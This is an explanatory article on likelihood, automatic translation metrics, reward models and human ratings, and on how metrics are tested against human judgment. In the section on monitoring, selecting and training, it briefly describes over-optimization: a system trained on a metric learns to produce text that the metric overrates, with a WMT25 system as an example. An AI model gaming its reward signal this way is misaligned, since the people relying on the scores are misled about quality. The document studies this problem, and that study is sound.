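# When Likelihood and Automatic Metrics Diverge from Human Judgments of Text Quality

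## Likelihood, metrics and human ratings as measures of text quality

Research on language technology usually defines the quality of a text by the judgment of competent readers. A translation is good if people who know both languages find it accurate and natural, and a chatbot's answer is good if people prefer it to the alternatives. Collecting these judgments is slow and expensive, so developers mostly use proxies, which are inexpensive scores that a computer can calculate. Some proxies use probability to measure how well a model predicts text that people wrote. Others compare a system's output with a human translation or summary, or come from a model trained to imitate human raters.

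Likelihood and automatic metrics sometimes agree with human judgments of text quality, and research on where they stop agreeing addresses two main questions. The first is what people choosing a training signal can learn from translation research. Translation researchers have checked automatic scores against human ratings for two decades, and developers of AI assistants now train on similar scores. The second is when a model can get better at predicting human text while people like the text it generates less, or the reverse.

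### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any beginning of a text it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of a whole text of n tokens (the bar reads "given"):

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text.

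Take the three-token text "She went home". Suppose a model gives "She" a probability of 1/8 as the first word, "went" 1/4 after "She", and "home" 1/2 after "She went". The text then has probability 1/64 and a log-likelihood of about −4.16 in natural logarithms, or −1.39 per token. Dropping the minus sign gives the cross-entropy, 1.39. Its exponential is the perplexity, here exactly 4. In general:

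cross-entropy = −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Cross-entropy is defined as H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p is the distribution the texts come from and q is the model's distribution. Nobody can write down p for human language, so researchers estimate the cross-entropy by averaging −log q(x) over a sample of human text.

*Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) interprets a perplexity of k as meaning that the model predicts as well as someone guessing at random among k words. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), perplexity is 1 for a model that always predicts the actual token with certainty, infinite for one that gives the actual token zero probability, and equal to the vocabulary size for one that gives every token the same probability. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and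 Martin (2025) trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two.

The test text must be held out from training; otherwise the model can score well from memory. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. (A model that cuts text into smaller pieces makes more and easier predictions, so its per-token average is not comparable.) They also warn that a gain in perplexity does not guarantee a gain on a task such as translation, though the two usually go together. *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* calls perplexity the best metric for evaluating language models, which is defensible if the aim is prediction.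 But held-out likelihood is measured on text written by people, so a model can have an excellent perplexity without generating any text. Every other measure in this section evaluates the system's own output.

### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same text:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

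The KL divergence from the distribution of human text, p, to the model's distribution, q, is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. It equals the cross-entropy H(p, q) minus the entropy of p, and the entropy of p does not depend on the model. Training a model to raise the likelihood of human text is therefore equivalent to reducing this divergence.

The order of p and q matters because the average runs over texts from p. Suppose a model answers "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, and after further training answers only "tea". The divergence from the new model to the old one is log 2, about 0.69, because the old model gave "tea" a probability of one half. The divergence from the old model to the new one is infinite, because the old model sometimes answers "coffee" and the new one never does. Developers who train on preferences commonly penalize the divergence from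 the new model to the old, and this penalty can stay fairly small even when the model stops producing some of its earlier answers.

### Scoring an output with and without a reference

A reference is a human-written translation or summary of the same source the system was given. A reference-based metric scores the system's output against the reference, and in some cases against the source as well. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, is the best-known example. Quality estimation scores the output using only the source.

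*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) illustrates the task with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" and the translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which a scorer might rate 25%. (WMT is the Conference on Machine Translation, which has compared translation systems every year since 2006.) A reference-based metric would also use a human translation, such as "We don't speak Italian". A quality estimator would have to detect from the Italian alone that "I" should be "we" and "Spanish" should be "Italian".

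A metric that compares a translation with a single reference may give a lower score to one that is good in a different way. Quality estimators often receive no label for the language that the user asked for. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) found systems that answered in Swahili when asked to translate into Maasai, an error that they expect quality estimation to miss.

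References are also becoming less purely human. Translators at WMT25 worked from scratch, but the organizers of WMT26 (2026) encouraged translators to edit machine output and planned to use no human references for many language pairs.

### How people rate text

The oldest scales separate meaning from style. In a 1966 report by ALPAC, a US committee on machine translation, raters judged fidelity and intelligibility. These are now called adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning of the source) and fluency (whether it is grammatical and natural). For example, "I don't speak Spanish!" would be a fluent but inadequate translation of most Spanish sentences. WMT used both as five-point scales in its first campaign, and some automatic scoring still separates them. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, describes a language model that scores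 adequacy and fluency separately, without a reference translation.

Direct assessment replaced the short scales with a single number from 0 to 100. WMT adopted it in 2017, with the emphasis on adequacy. It is quick, and any competent bilingual can do it, but the scores vary a good deal, so organizers need many ratings per system.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, name its category and grade its severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets the penalty at 1 point for most minor errors, 5 for a major error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. If a rater marked "I" and "Spanish" in the example as major errors and the exclamation mark as minor punctuation, the penalty would be 10.1. The weight of 5 is partly a convention.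 Freitag and colleagues tried weights for major errors from 1 to 10 and kept the one that best balanced a stable ranking of systems against the ability to tell them apart. When WMT26 converts error marks from automatic systems into a score out of 100, it uses weights of 2.5 for minor errors and 10 for major ones, a ratio of four instead of five.

The choice of raters and protocol can change a ranking substantially. Freitag and colleagues had professionals apply MQM to Chinese–English translations that crowd workers had already scored for WMT. The crowd workers had ranked one human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation.

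MQM is expensive, though, and its penalties grow with the length of the text. A passage with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same passage repeated twice loses 20. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters mark minor and major errors without naming categories, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In their trial on 13 English–German translations, ESA and a new round of MQM each agreed with an earlier MQM campaign on 94.9% of the pairs of systems. The median paragraph took 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM.

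The same trial shows that human scores can vary widely between groups of raters. Raters in the earlier MQM campaign had marked 3.37 errors per passage. The new MQM raters, also experienced professionals, marked 0.53 in the same translations. Agreement on ESA scores also varies by language. At WMT25, the correlation between raters ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The groups of raters were small, so neither extreme deserves much weight, but any comparison of a proxy with human judgment still needs to specify who the raters were and what instructions they followed.

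*Contrastive ESA* (2026) introduces the newest variant, in which raters evaluate several translations at once. WMT26 chose it for a large campaign. *In the Blind* (2026) reports 102,060 rated items in the published data and 561,481 marked errors, across 48 systems.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A rater can also say which of two outputs is better instead of scoring them. WMT ranked systems from such comparisons between 2008 and 2016 because they took less effort than adequacy and fluency scores and raters agreed more often. Comparisons are now a standard source of training data for chatbots, where there may be no source text to be faithful to and no agreed list of errors. A system's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

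A win rate describes outputs that people have already compared. To score a new output, developers need a rule that connects choices to numbers, and the usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each output has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

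Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to another score.

A reward model is a model that produces r for any prompt and response. Developers usually start from a trained language model and replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number. Then they show it pairs in which a rater has picked a winner, and adjust it to reduce

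loss = −log P(winner preferred to loser)

averaged over all pairs. If the model puts the winner one point ahead, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the loser one point ahead, 1.31. This loss is a negative log-likelihood too. What the reward model learns to predict is raters' choices, where a language model learns to predict the text itself, and nothing in the mathematics obliges the two to favor the same outputs.

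The formula assumes that one number per output can account for every rater's choices. Suppose half the raters strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones. Across the whole group, short and long answers are chosen equally often, so the reward model scores them the same, as it would if no rater cared about length.

### Monitoring, selecting and training

People use proxies for text quality in three ways, and a score that is adequate for one use can be unsafe for another. In monitoring, they read the score to see how a system is doing, without acting on the outputs. In selection, they use it to choose among candidate outputs for one input or among whole systems. The most demanding use is as a training target, where an algorithm adjusts the system to raise the score.

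A proxy's errors matter more in some uses than in others. Its score can be treated as true quality plus some error. When a developer monitors a system over thousands of outputs, errors in both directions largely cancel, provided that they don't favor one kind of system. Errors matter more when a developer picks the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates, because the winner will tend to be an output whose error raised its score. Training can make the problem worse, since the system can learn to produce whatever the metric overrates, including kinds of text that weren't included when the metric was last compared with human judgments. Past some point, text can get worse as its score rises, which is known as over-optimization.

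At WMT25, 36 teams took part and the organizers could not afford human ratings for every system, so they used a combination of automatic scores to pick about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. The organizers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautioned that the automatic ranking might favor the teams that had used similar metrics to choose among their own candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had trained on two automatic scorers closely related to ones in the organizers' combination, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one.

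Human raters disagreed with the automatic ranking. Kocmi and colleagues report in the WMT25 findings that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, while Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked between eighth and twelfth for English to Japanese. They suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training on metrics may be a reason, but a single system isn't enough to confirm this. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the smaller, openly available models in ten language pairs, so training on metrics had not made it a bad translator. For WMT26, the organizers planned instead to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and to publish no automatic ranking beforehand.

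## How a metric is tested against human judgment

Researchers test a metric by measuring how closely its scores agree with human ratings of the same outputs, a procedure called meta-evaluation. WMT has ranked translation metrics this way every year since 2007. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, point out that the ranking influences which metrics other researchers adopt, and that those metrics influence the next generation of translation systems. A flaw in the test can therefore affect how later systems are built.

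To test a metric, organizers collect translations of the same source texts, often from ten to twenty systems, and have people rate them. They then run the metric on the same translations and calculate a statistic for how well the two sets of scores agree. At the system level, they average each system's scores and compare the dozen or so averages. At the segment level, they compare scores for single sentences or paragraphs, of which there may be thousands.

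### Four measures of agreement

Suppose people rated four systems on a scale from 0 to 100, and a metric scored them too:

| System | Average human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 88 | 71 |
| C | 86 | 72 |
| D | 60 | 40 |

Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. If h is a system's human score, m its metric score, and h̄ and m̄ the averages over all systems, then:

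r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here it is 0.99, yet the metric ranks A, B and C in the reverse of the human order. System D is so much worse than the others that giving it a low score is nearly enough to produce a perfect correlation.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. The metric agrees with the raters on the three pairs that include D and disagrees on the other three, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%, the level expected from random guessing. Kendall's tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which is 0 here. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so both statistics rank metrics identically.

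Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. Subtracting 30 points from every metric score would leave r unchanged, so a high r doesn't show whether a translation that scores 70 is fit to publish. Pairwise accuracy and tau depend on neither the level of the scores nor the size of the differences between them. Swapping A and B, which are two points apart, lowers either measure as much as putting D above A.

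Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy as a remedy. For each pair of systems, they randomly swap the two systems' human scores on individual segments, recalculate the difference between the averages, and repeat this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that nobody can tell them apart. They do the same with the metric's scores, and the pair contributes

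1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

to an average over all pairs. If people slightly favored A over B (p = 0.4) and the metric slightly favored B (p = 0.6), the metric earns 0.8 for the pair instead of nothing. If the metric favored A with great confidence (p = 0.01), it earns 0.61 instead of full marks, because the raters were unsure. Soft pairwise accuracy still ignores whether a difference is large enough to matter, since a tiny but consistent lead and a huge one both give p-values near 0.

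WMT started with a rank correlation in 2007, then switched to Pearson correlation in 2014, pairwise accuracy in 2021 and soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. Thompson and colleagues note that some changes brought back old problems. Pairwise accuracy reduced the influence of outliers but again ignored the size of differences. It also produced many ties. On the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracies between them. Soft pairwise accuracy gave each metric its own value and raised the number of statistically significant differences between metrics from 108 to 163, out of 210 comparisons. It therefore separates more metrics, but doesn't necessarily rank them more accurately, because there is no true ranking to check it against.

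### Why systems are easier to rank than single outputs

A metric can be good at ranking systems and poor at scoring single translations, because averaging over many texts removes much of its error. Suppose one system's translations are always 1 point better than another's, and the metric's error in measuring that difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. On any one text, the metric scores the better translation higher only 54% of the time. Over 1,000 texts, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 10/√1000, or about 0.3 points, and the metric ranks the better system higher more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that consistently favor one system.

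Published correlations between metrics and human judgments are higher for whole systems than for single outputs. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that reference-based metrics at WMT 2019 generally had system-level correlations above 0.8. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports correlations calculated separately for each segment of the WMT 2024 English–German data and then averaged. No metric reached 0.42, and BLEU's average was 0.20. Because the years and rating methods differ, these figures show only the rough size of the gap. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) reports the same pattern outside translation, with metrics that were reasonable indicators for whole systems but unreliable for sentences. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) also found low sentence-level correlations. A good system-level result is therefore weak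 support for using a metric to pick the best of several candidate outputs, or as a training target, since both uses depend on scores for single outputs.

Ties also complicate segment-level evaluation, because raters often find two translations equally good. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) found that between 15% and 53% of pairs had tied human scores in the WMT test sets they examined. The WMT23 organizers gave metrics credit for predicting ties. Metrics that output long decimals almost never give two translations the same score, so the organizers treated scores as tied if they differed by less than a threshold. They set each metric's threshold to the value that gave it the best result on the test data.

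This favored metrics with fine-grained scores. Perrella and colleagues showed this by adding tiny random noise to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, which uses GPT-4 to produce whole-number, MQM-style scores. The noise carries no information about quality, but on a version of the test data with no ties in the human scores, the noisy copy ranked second among the metrics they compared, while the original ranked second to last.

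### How the choice of systems changes the result

Two of the 22 English–German systems at WMT 2019 were far worse than the rest, like System D in the example. Mathur and colleagues found that removing them lowered the correlation with human judgments from 0.92 to −0.01 for YiSi-2, a quality estimator. BLEU fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while YiSi-1, a reference-based metric, fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. The two outliers had made YiSi-2 look excellent and had hidden most of the difference between BLEU and YiSi-1.

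Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. Most metrics overrated one poor Gujarati–English system, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Because that mistake is evidence about the metrics, Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers.

In the same data, the WMT organizers had found that correlations fell toward zero or below it in 7 of 18 language pairs as they narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. Metrics seemed to stop working on good translations. To test this, Mathur and colleagues calculated the correlation for every run of four neighboring systems, from the worst to the best. For German–English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. Those two groups share three systems, so the swing mostly reflects how unreliable a correlation based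 on four data points is. Across language pairs, Mathur and colleagues found no consistent relationship between system quality and metric reliability. They suggest that correlations drop when systems are close in quality.

Correlation falls in a narrow range even with plenty of data. Suppose a metric's score is a straight-line function of quality plus an error of constant size. Then r² is the share of the variance in metric scores that comes from quality, and 1 − r² is the share that comes from error. If the standard deviation of quality shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the first part shrinks to r²u² and the second stays the same. The new correlation is:

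r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.9 falls to about 0.53 when u is 0.3, even though the metric makes exactly the same errors. The 0.9 is reliable for telling good systems from terrible ones, but a developer comparing this month's system with last month's is working in the narrow range and should expect something closer to 0.53 or lower.

Old ratings may not cover the range of quality that newer systems produce. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (2019), Peyrard found that metrics which behaved alike on summaries from older systems disagreed strongly about the high-scoring summaries typical of newer ones. Without human ratings of such summaries, nobody could say which metric was right. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal and Farinhas, 2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations in which raters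 had marked no errors, and found that the metrics often over- or underestimated quality.

The mix of systems also affects whether the test favors metrics that track adequacy or metrics that track fluency. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, split the MQM penalties in five WMT datasets into adequacy and fluency errors. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric could agree with only one of the two rankings. The total MQM score mostly followed adequacy. Raters may penalize adequacy errors more heavily, but the choice of systems also contributed, because the systems' scores varied more in adequacy (average variance 0.36) than in fluency (0.12).

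To see how much this mattered, they built artificial systems with more balanced differences. The first system took the most adequate available translation of each source text, the second took the second most adequate, and so on. They built another series the same way, ranking translations by fluency. The quality estimator CometKiwi 22 XXL, which leans toward adequacy, had the highest pairwise accuracy of 13 metrics on the original data but came seventh on the artificial systems. The team's own trained version of the metric MetricX rose from seventh to third.

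Shayegh and Kazemi object that no real system resembles these artificial ones. They keep the real systems and weight them unequally, changing the weights as little as possible, to reach a chosen value of

β = variance of adequacy / (variance of adequacy + variance of fluency)

The variances that Shayegh and colleagues published give a β of about 0.69 for English–German in 2024 and 0.88 for Chinese–English in 2023. A metric can therefore rise or fall between datasets without any change in how it works. There is no correct β, because nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems. A hospital would presumably want a high value, while a publisher of novels might accept a lower one.

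### Metrics that cannot see what they are scoring

A metric can also agree with human ratings for reasons unrelated to the translation. Long sentences full of names are harder to translate, so human raters give their translations lower scores on average. A metric that gave low scores to long source sentences would correlate positively with human judgment across a whole test set, but it would be useless for choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

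Perrella and colleagues trained three "sentinel" metrics on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022, giving one only the source text, one only the reference, and one only the translation. The first two can't evaluate the translation because they never receive it. The third can score fluency but can't check whether the translation preserves the source's meaning.

They then entered the sentinels in the WMT23 rankings. When they calculated one correlation over all Chinese–English translations, the source-only sentinel came fourth (metrics without a statistically significant difference can share a rank). GEMBA-MQM, which was not trained on human ratings, came seventh, and COMET, a widely used metric that was, came ninth. When they calculated a separate correlation for the translations of each source and averaged the results, the source-only and reference-only sentinels inevitably dropped to last place,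 because they give every translation of a source the same score. GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first.

Some leading metrics may have learned the same shortcuts. XCOMET-Ensemble, which shared first place in the pooled ranking, correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.75) than with the human ratings (0.65). It almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, though raters found many of those perfect or nearly so. This evidence isn't conclusive, because XCOMET and the sentinels have similar designs and largely the same training data, which would make their scores similar anyway.

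Predicting difficulty is useful for building test sets, and Kocmi and colleagues describe how the WMT25 organizers used an improved version of the source-only sentinel to select hard texts for theirs. Comparing only translations of the same source, however, no longer tests whether a metric's scores mean the same thing from one text to the next. Someone deciding which of a thousand translations to send to a human editor needs scores that are comparable across texts. The comparison within each source is the relevant test when a metric is used to choose among candidate translations of one text.

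That comparison has a statistical weakness, however. With a dozen or two translations per source, a separate correlation for each source is unstable. If every translation of a sentence is perfect except for one with a trivial slip, the slip becomes an extreme outlier and dominates the result. Dilanni and Deutsch proposed pairwise difference Pearson to avoid this. They take the difference in human score, Δh, and in metric score, Δm, for every pair of translations of the same source, in both orders. Then they pool the differences from all sources into one correlation. Because each difference appears with both signs, the averages are zero and the formula reduces to:

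PDP = ΣΔhΔm / √(ΣΔh² × ΣΔm²)

The calculation excludes pairs from different sources and counts a trivial error as a small difference. On the WMT24 English–German data, the source-only and reference-only sentinels scored exactly zero. The translation-only sentinel ranked 16th of 26, compared with sixth under pairwise accuracy with ties.

Dilanni and Deutsch also treated two new rounds of human ratings of the WMT23 English–German translations as if they were metrics. These ratings came first and second under the new statistic, but fifth and eighth under pairwise accuracy with ties. This is good evidence for the new statistic if one accepts that a second expert's ratings should rank above any metric. However, one extreme score can distort the new statistic more than it distorts pairwise accuracy.

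### Errors in the human ratings

All of these statistics treat the human score as correct, but human raters can disagree. In the Chinese–English rankings that Freitag and colleagues published, crowd workers and professional translators rated the same nine sets of translations and agreed on the order of 18 of the 36 pairs. The crowd's ratings therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 50% when scored as a metric against the professionals' ratings. Much of the disagreement comes from the human translation that the crowd ranked last. Without it, the two groups agree on 18 of 28 pairs, or 64%, and the remaining systems were fairly close in quality.

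A metric that correctly ranked the human translation near the top would have scored worse for doing so when tested against the crowd ratings. Freitag and colleagues found that most metrics agreed with the experts more closely than the original WMT ratings did. Metrics that use representations from pretrained language models could outperform the crowd workers. Some of the apparent failures of metrics before 2021 may therefore have been due to errors by the raters.

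Agreement is low even among professional raters. The highest and lowest agreement figures at WMT25 came from groups of only three or four people, so the larger groups are more informative. Kocmi and colleagues report average correlations between raters of 0.23 for English–Chinese, with 39 raters, and 0.28 for English–Japanese, with 40. These raters were native speakers with professional experience in translation or linguistics. Neither their speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. Range restriction may explain part of the low agreement, since correlations tend to be lower when the translations are uniformly good and differ little in quality.

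This noise limits how well any metric can correlate with human scores. If two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.28 and their errors are independent, even a metric that always gave a translation's true quality would have a correlation of only √0.28, or about 0.53, with one rater's scores. Averaging two ratings per segment, the number WMT25 collected, raises the limit to about 0.66. A segment-level correlation of 0.4 is therefore better than it looks, because the maximum is about 0.66 rather than 1.

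### When a metric beats a human sample

Error in human ratings can be variance, which changes from one sample of ratings to another and shrinks as the sample grows, or bias, which remains however large the sample is. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) treats human ratings as unbiased but highly variable, and metrics as biased but less variable. On these assumptions, a metric can be more reliable than human ratings for identifying the better of two systems.

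Suppose the true gap between two systems is 1 point out of 100, and individual human ratings have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 ratings per system, the standard error of the measured gap is about 2.8 points, and the worse system gets the higher average rating 36% of the time. A metric with almost no variance that understates the better system's lead by half a point would still rank the two correctly every time. If it understated the lead by 1.5 points, it would rank them incorrectly every time, and more test data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

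Wei and Jia compared metrics with human rankings on 1,324 pairs of systems translating into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. BERTScore, which compares the translation with a reference using a language model's internal representations of words, ranked 10.2% of pairs differently from the human raters, and BLEU ranked 14.1% differently. Wei and Jia resampled the data to separate the metrics' bias from noise in the human labels, and estimated that bias accounted for most of the disagreement (8.6 percentage points for BERTScore and 12.7 for BLEU). After correcting for noise, BERTScore was about as accurate as 600 human ratings per system.

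Human evaluation is least reliable when the differences between systems are small. Wei and Jia calculate that detecting a gap of 1 point reliably takes at least 10,000 ratings, even from an annotator who always gives a sentence its correct score, because sentences vary in quality. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT 2019 were less than 3 points apart. BERTScore differed significantly in more than half of the system pairs whose human ratings did not. This shows that the metric is consistent but not that it is right, because a biased score can differ significantly and still rank the worse system higher.

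The weak point of the argument is the assumption that human ratings are unbiased, which Wei and Jia acknowledge. They define the true score as the average that an unlimited number of WMT's own raters, many of them crowd workers, would give. If crowd workers systematically underrate good human translations, as the comparison with professionals suggests, collecting more of their ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The figure of 600 ratings is also an average over particular systems from particular years. A metric's bias can be different for a new kind of system, and this can't be detected from the metric's low variance. Detecting it requires fresh human ratings, and methods such as prediction-powered evaluation use a small number of them to correct the bias.

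## Twenty years of metrics in machine translation

For most of the past two decades, translation researchers measured their progress with BLEU, and they designed many later metrics to fix its weaknesses. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 because they wanted a score that developers could compute after every small change to a system.

### How BLEU works

BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. A sequence of n words is an n-gram. For each length from one word to four, the calculation starts with a precision:

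pₙ = n-grams in the translation that match the reference / all n-grams in the translation

An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, known as clipping, ten repetitions of "the" would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "the". If the reference contains it twice, clipping lowers the precision to 2/10.

BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

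BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the translation and r the length of the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though papers usually multiply them by 100.

Suppose the reference translation is "The committee rejected the proposal because it cost too much". One system produces the same sentence but with "accepted" instead of "rejected". Another produces "The panel turned down the proposal because it was too expensive".

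| | Near-copy with "accepted" | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Single words (p₁) | 9/10 | 6/11 |
| Two-word sequences (p₂) | 7/9 | 3/10 |
| Three-word sequences (p₃) | 5/8 | 2/9 |
| Four-word sequences (p₄) | 4/7 | 1/8 |
| BLEU | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The near-copy reverses the meaning and scores almost three times as high as the correct paraphrase. The near-copy's one wrong word rules out matches only for the few sequences that contain it. The paraphrase has a four-word match, "the proposal because it", but if the system had written "since" instead of "because", p₃ and p₄ would be zero, making the whole score zero.

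BLEU has a brevity penalty because precision alone would favor fragments. The four words "the proposal because it" have a precision of 1 at every n-gram length. The reference has 10 words, so the penalty is e^(1 − 10/4), and BLEU falls to 0.22.

Developers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches from all sentences before dividing, so a zero on one sentence has little effect. Zeros do make BLEU a poor score for single sentences, and some software adds a small correction to avoid them.

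BLEU accounts for word order only by matching sequences of two or more words. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) points out that cutting a translation wherever a two-word sequence fails to match, then reordering the pieces, loses no matches. A translation of k words with b matching pairs can be rearranged in at least (k − b)! ways. The near-copy above has ten words and seven matching pairs, which gives 3! = 6 arrangements. One of them, "The proposal because it cost too much accepted the committee", also scores 0.71. For an 18-word translation from a 2005 evaluation, the formula gives 40,320 arrangements, and for some longer ones more than 10⁷³. No system of the time produced most of these arrangements, so the calculation proves that BLEU can go badly wrong but is little evidence of how often it does.

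### Characters, embeddings, trained metrics and prompted judges

chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, usually up to six characters long. This gives partial credit for a different form of the right word, which matters in languages with many endings. If a system writes "rejects" and the reference has "rejected", BLEU finds no match. Four of the five three-character sequences in "rejects" also occur in "rejected", so the precision P is 4/5. chrF also uses recall, R, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation, which here is 4/6. The standard version gives recall more weight:

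F = 5PR / (4P + R)

For these three-character sequences, F is 0.69. A synonym with a different spelling still adds very little to the score, and the near-copy with "accepted" would score higher than the paraphrase.

BERTScore replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning. A pretrained language model turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The metric pairs each word in the translation with the most similar word in the reference, and vice versa, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average similarity over the translation's words is the precision P, the average over the reference's words is the recall R, and the score is 2PR/(P + R). YiSi-1 works in much the same way but gives rare words more weight, so a translation loses more for omitting "proposal" than for omitting "the", whereas BLEU penalizes both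 omissions equally. Because "accepted" and "rejected" occur in similar contexts, their vectors may be close, and a translation that reverses the meaning by swapping them can lose little of its score under embedding-based metrics.

Trained metrics learn from human ratings. COMET-22, the version that Lavie and colleagues ran at WMT25, turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and predicts a score from all three. Its developers trained it largely on direct assessments from WMT campaigns between 2017 and 2019. COMETKiwi is a similar model that works without the reference. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters. It trained first on 0–100 ratings and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores, with a label in the input for the type of score to predict. Trained metrics can recognize good paraphrases, but they are less reliable on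 languages and kinds of text that their training ratings didn't cover. Lavie and colleagues add that these metrics tend to give low scores to translations into languages with little training data, because such translations were usually worse in the past.

GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, needs no training on ratings. It asks a general-purpose language model to score a translation given the source, with or without a reference translation. The quality of the scores depends heavily on the model. Lavie and colleagues sent the same kind of prompt to 12 language models, and the models' agreement with people about which systems were better ranged from 0.53, close to uninformative, to 0.85.

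### BLEU's record from 2002 to 2021

The original evidence for BLEU was encouraging but small. Papineni and colleagues showed that it ranked five sets of Chinese–English translations much as people did, and that its scores separated human translations from machine ones. They recommended it to developers for quickly weeding out bad ideas.

The first large test came from Microsoft. *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality* (Coughlin, 2003) compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations, collected over two years and covering seven sets of language data. Most evaluations used 250 sentences from computer manuals and support documents. Four to seven raters scored each sentence from 1 to 4 by comparing it with one reference translation, without seeing the source.

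Across all 124 evaluations, the correlation between BLEU and the human averages was 0.81. BLEU did much better when two systems had translated the same sentences: BLEU scores and human ratings ranked the systems in the same order in 59 of 62 such comparisons, and in two of the three disagreements the human scores differed by less than 0.01. But on eight evaluations that used debates from the Canadian parliament, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Coughlin suspected that debates allow many more good translations than computer manuals, where editors enforce consistent wording, though eight evaluations are too few to establish this.

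Coughlin also noticed that raters rarely gave a perfect score to translations that didn't copy the reference. Among the English–Spanish translations with a perfect average of 4.0, 69% were identical to the reference. The raters were not experts in computing and worked quickly on isolated sentences, and Coughlin concluded that they behaved like "expensive, slow versions of BLEU". This weakens the result, because if raters judge a translation by how closely it matches a reference, a metric that does the same will agree with them whether or not either measures quality.

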